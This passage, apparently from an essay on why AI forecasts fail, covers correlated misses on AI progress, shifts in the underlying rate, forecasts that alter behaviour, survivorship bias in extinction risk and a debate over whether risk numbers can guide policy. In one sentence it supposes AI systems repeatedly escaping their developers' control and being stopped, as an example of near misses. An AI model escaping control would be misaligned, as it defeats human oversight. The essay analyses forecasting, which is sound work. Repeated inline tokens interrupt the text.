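Five of the forecasts in the table were too low, as were the Millennium forecasts. They all depended on how good AI models became, so they don't count as six separate failures. Todd traces many of his errors to a single uncertainty. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier pace, so he often forecast something in between. That was reasonable, but it meant he would be wrong in the same direction on many questions.

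Suppose forecasters had given a 20% chance that fast progress would continue, and its continuation caused all six misses. The chance of all six misses would then have been 20%, compared with about 1 in 16,000 if they had been independent and each had a 20% chance. With a correlation of 0.8 between each pair, the six misses have an effective sample size of 1.2.

Some experts who spoke to Alexander don't think AI forecasting has a problem. In their view, a good method will sometimes fail, and when many questions depend on one surprise, it will fail on all of them together. The results of 2025 and 2026 alone can't refute this view.

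It has more trouble explaining repeated errors in the same direction. Forecasters also underestimated AI test scores in the 2019 Metaculus tournament and in the XPT. An unbiased median forecast should be too low about half the time, so the chance of being too low in four rounds running is about 6% if forecasters see the results of each round before forecasting the next. These rounds overlapped, though, and the survey for 2025 was close on some measures. People also tend to remember the misses. Forecasters probably do have some tendency to underestimate AI, but the evidence for its size comes from a few rounds, not dozens of questions.

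### What each method assumes will stay the same

When researchers pool forecasts, they assume that events given the same probability will keep happening at the same rate. The history of the Millennium problems is a reference class of human attempts, so it was a sensible guide as long as only humans were trying, but forecasters could not have learned from it when that would change.

A proxy question works only if the link between the proxy and the event holds steady. AI reached 94% on FrontierMath and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, in the same month. Todd had expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. With such a gap, AI could have done very well on FrontierMath for years without solving a Millennium problem. The link between AI's abilities and the economy was looser, since much better models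 had still not visibly changed growth or employment.

Choosing forecasters by their records assumes that their skill carries over to new subjects. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitics, where most things change slowly and forecasts of little change are often right. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent AI progress the most. A habit of expecting little change could explain both superforecasters' accuracy on geopolitics and their underestimates of AI progress.

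Other methods extrapolate from small events to large ones. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and the physics connecting these to large ones doesn't change. But developers replace their AI models every few months, and each new model may fail in different ways. Even for earthquakes, a much steadier process, seismologists found that hybrid models fitted to five years of data did worse over the next ten.

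### A forecaster who was right until the rate changed

A good record can hide a change in the process. For example, a forecaster gives 2% to each of 1,000 independent events whose true probability is 2%. The true probability then rises to 10%, but the forecaster still gives 2% to each of another 100 events.

| | Before the change | After the change | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
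| Events implied by the forecasts | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Events that happen on average | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Standard deviations above the forecast | 0 | 5.7 | 1.7 |

If a forecaster always gives a 2% chance, and the true rate is 2% for the first 1,000 forecasts but 10% for the next 100, we would expect about 30 events in all. That is an overall rate of 2.7%, and a standard test wouldn't reject the forecaster, although the latest forecasts are too low by a factor of five. Testing only the last 100 forecasts would make the error obvious, because ten or more events would happen only about once in 30,000 times if the rate were still 2%. But we would have to know when the rate changed to choose those 100.

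Even that wouldn't help soon after the change. At the new rate of 10%, there is a 12% chance that none of the first 20 events happens, and the forecaster would then look better than ever. A rival who says 10% gains an average of 0.084 nats on each new question, so it takes about 36 questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the rival's favor. By then, three or four of the events will typically have happened, which is acceptable for product launches but not for catastrophes.

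### Forecasts that change what people do

A forecast can also be wrong because people believed it. Suppose a catastrophe has a 20% chance if governments do nothing and a 2% chance if they impose strict rules, which they will do if experts put the risk at 10% or more. If the experts publish 20%, governments act and the risk falls to 2%, a tenth of the forecast. If they publish 2%, governments do nothing and the risk is 20%, ten times the forecast.

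A published forecast can still be accurate if the government response grows gradually with the forecast risk. If the risk would be 20% without a forecast, and each percentage point in the published forecast leads to safety work that removes 0.6 points of risk, a forecast of 12.5% produces a risk of 12.5%. To find that number, the experts have to predict how people will react to the forecast as well as how AI will behave.

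Experts can instead publish separate forecasts for a world with the rules and one without. This is more useful to governments, but organisers can score only the forecast for the world that occurs. A warning that prevents a catastrophe will also look like a false alarm to anyone who checks only whether the catastrophe happened.

For AI, it is especially hard to define what a world without safety work would look like. A reader of an essay on AI forecasts compared the problem with asteroids. If people would certainly deflect a large asteroid, the chance of being hit is close to zero, but that doesn't mean nobody needs to prepare. With asteroids, we can estimate the risk without any human response. With climate change, we can at least imagine companies that ignore their emissions. But AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a good product, so it isn't clear which of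 their efforts a forecaster should count as safety work and leave out.

Expectations can also make an event happen sooner. OpenAI set its model to work on the six problems after rumours spread that two of them had already been resolved. Someone who forecast the date of a solution from the mathematics alone would not have accounted for the effect of these rumours.

### Catastrophes that leave nobody to record them

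In the two-period example, the events eventually revealed the change. A change in extinction risk would not show up this way, because survivors' records never include their own extinction, whether the risk is low, high or rising.

If 1,000 planets each have a 1% chance of extinction per year, about 366 will still have inhabitants after a century. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, about 990 will. Historians on all the surviving planets will find that extinction has never happened there, so if they estimate the risk from that frequency, they will all get zero.

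A record without catastrophes is still some evidence of safety. Of the 1,356 surviving planets, 73% are low-risk, so survivors who began by thinking the two kinds equally likely should now think their planet is more likely to be low-risk. One objection is that survivors couldn't have observed anything else, so they shouldn't treat their survival as evidence. This has some force for the distant past, since if an early catastrophe had wiped out our ancestors, we would never have been born. It is less convincing for forecasts that people make today about the next ten years, because those people already exist and have a real chance of not surviving the decade.

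Near misses are useful evidence about the risk of catastrophe because people survive to report them. If AI systems repeatedly got out of their developers' control and people stopped them each time, that would suggest a high risk even though no catastrophe had occurred. But to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the number of near misses, we would need to know how many near misses there are for each catastrophe, and that ratio could change as AI systems become harder to stop.

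### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object to such forecasts in academic research or private decisions. But a government that wants to restrict AI, for instance by limiting the release of open models, has to justify this to the people who will be burdened by it. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can't do that with a number that has no sound method behind it.

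Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to support a probability. One is to use past cases, as car insurers do with accident records. They accept that there is never a single correct reference class, or set of past cases to compare with, but say that choosing one is harder for some events than for others. Insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data they choose. Political events are harder, but Greece leaving the euro could still be compared with other failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. For AI extinction, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

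A forecaster can also use a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no comparable theory exists for AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Their written explanations contained hardly any quantitative models.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that you can't tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine forecaster F, who always reports the true probability, and forecaster G, who does the same but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, they calculate that we would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would outscore G with the log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

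Those figures depend on F and G forecasting different events, so that luck on ordinary questions hides the small difference between them. If they forecast the same events, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1%, so only the rare events matter. About 1,100 independent rare events would then be enough with the log score, or 110,000 events in all. A larger exaggeration takes fewer events to detect. If someone says 1% for events whose true probability is one in a million, about 300 events that don't happen favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that nobody could detect this kind of bias. But detecting it in forecasts of AI extinction would take hundreds of independent events like AI extinction, so their conclusion holds for the case they care about.

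Narayanan and Kapoor also think that forecasters have reasons to lean high. They argue that people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They also expect the log score's heavy penalty for a mistaken zero to push unsure forecasters towards the upper end of their range. The scoring argument is weaker than it looks, because a forecast towards the upper end can be the correct one. Suppose someone thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The average is 2.8%, which is higher than three of the four values. A proper score rewards reporting that average, which is also the right number for estimating expected harm.

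In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, a Metaculus employee argued that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but hide them in words such as "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is a forecast. Nuclear war, too, lacks a clear reference class, since nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, but governments still have to judge whether the next war might involve them.

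The reply also defends forecasts as a way to track changing evidence. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. This rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing articles saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This is a good example of what forecasters can do, but wars are common enough for them to learn from earlier ones, and this question resolved within weeks.

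Numbers also make it easier to find mistakes in reasoning. In one of the reply's own examples, someone puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures are inconsistent because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the person's total. Someone who had said only that the risk was "negligible" would not have noticed the inconsistency.

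Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly that nobody can justify choosing an estimate of 1% over 0.01%, and that a law should not depend on the difference. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates. The reply is right that officials can't avoid judging the risk, because even doing nothing relies on an assumption about it. Knowing which events would make people change their estimates helps officials make that judgment, even if the estimates are poor.

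The record since then poses some problems for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores, but people have often got those wrong too. They also advise giving more weight to trained forecasters than to AI experts, but the experts did better at forecasting recent AI progress. The Metaculus employee suggested trusting people less if AI's progress keeps surprising them. By that standard, we should now trust many superforecasters less on AI, though their errors about how fast AI improves don't necessarily mean they are wrong about whether it will kill us.

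### What forecasters can do about change

One remedy is to give recent outcomes more weight. In the two-period example, suppose each outcome counts half as much as one that came 50 forecasts later. After 100 forecasts at the new rate, the weighted average is typically 8%, compared with 2.7% if all outcomes count equally. But the weighted average is noisier when the rate hasn't changed. At a steady 2%, its standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for an ordinary average of 1,000 outcomes. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the recent past will usually contain no cases, so weighting it more heavily provides almost no information.

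Forecasters can also model the trend. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters commonly allow for this by extrapolating the odds, which are the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. FrontierMath's odds grew about 34-fold between November 2024 and the end of 2025, as the score rose from 2% to 40.7%. At the same pace, the score would have reached 89% by the end of September 2026, close to the actual 94% and far above what most experts expected. But a trend line starting a month later, when o3 had just scored 24%, would have predicted only 55%. A trend model allows for a changing level but assumes a constant pace, and its forecast can depend heavily on the starting date.

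Forecasters can account for the possibility that the process will change. Suppose an event has a 2% chance this year, and each year there is a 5% chance that the rate jumps permanently to 10%. Next year's forecast should then be about 2.4%, but the forecast for twenty years from now should be about 7%, because the rate will probably have jumped by then. For distant events, the chance of a jump can matter more than the current rate, and it is usually the part of the forecast with the least data behind it.

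Finally, forecasters can say in advance what would make them abandon a forecast. Someone who forecasts 2% could promise to drop it if the evidence ever favors a rival's forecast of 10% by 20 to 1. If 2% is right, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%. However, the forecaster must start weighing the evidence afresh from time to time, in case the rate changes. If the rate rises from 2% to 10% after 1,000 outcomes, the earlier evidence for 2% means it would take about 640 more outcomes to reach 20 to 1, instead of 36 with a fresh start. If the forecaster starts afresh every January, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% a year.

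Nobody can keep such a count for an AI takeover, so the promise has to refer to something else. In 2025, a LEAP panelist who gave AI a 20% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2030 could have written down that a solution before 2027 would mean their picture of AI progress was wrong. They could also have listed which of their other forecasts relied on that picture. Everyone would then have known in September 2026 which forecasts to discard, although the panelist would still have had to work out replacements.
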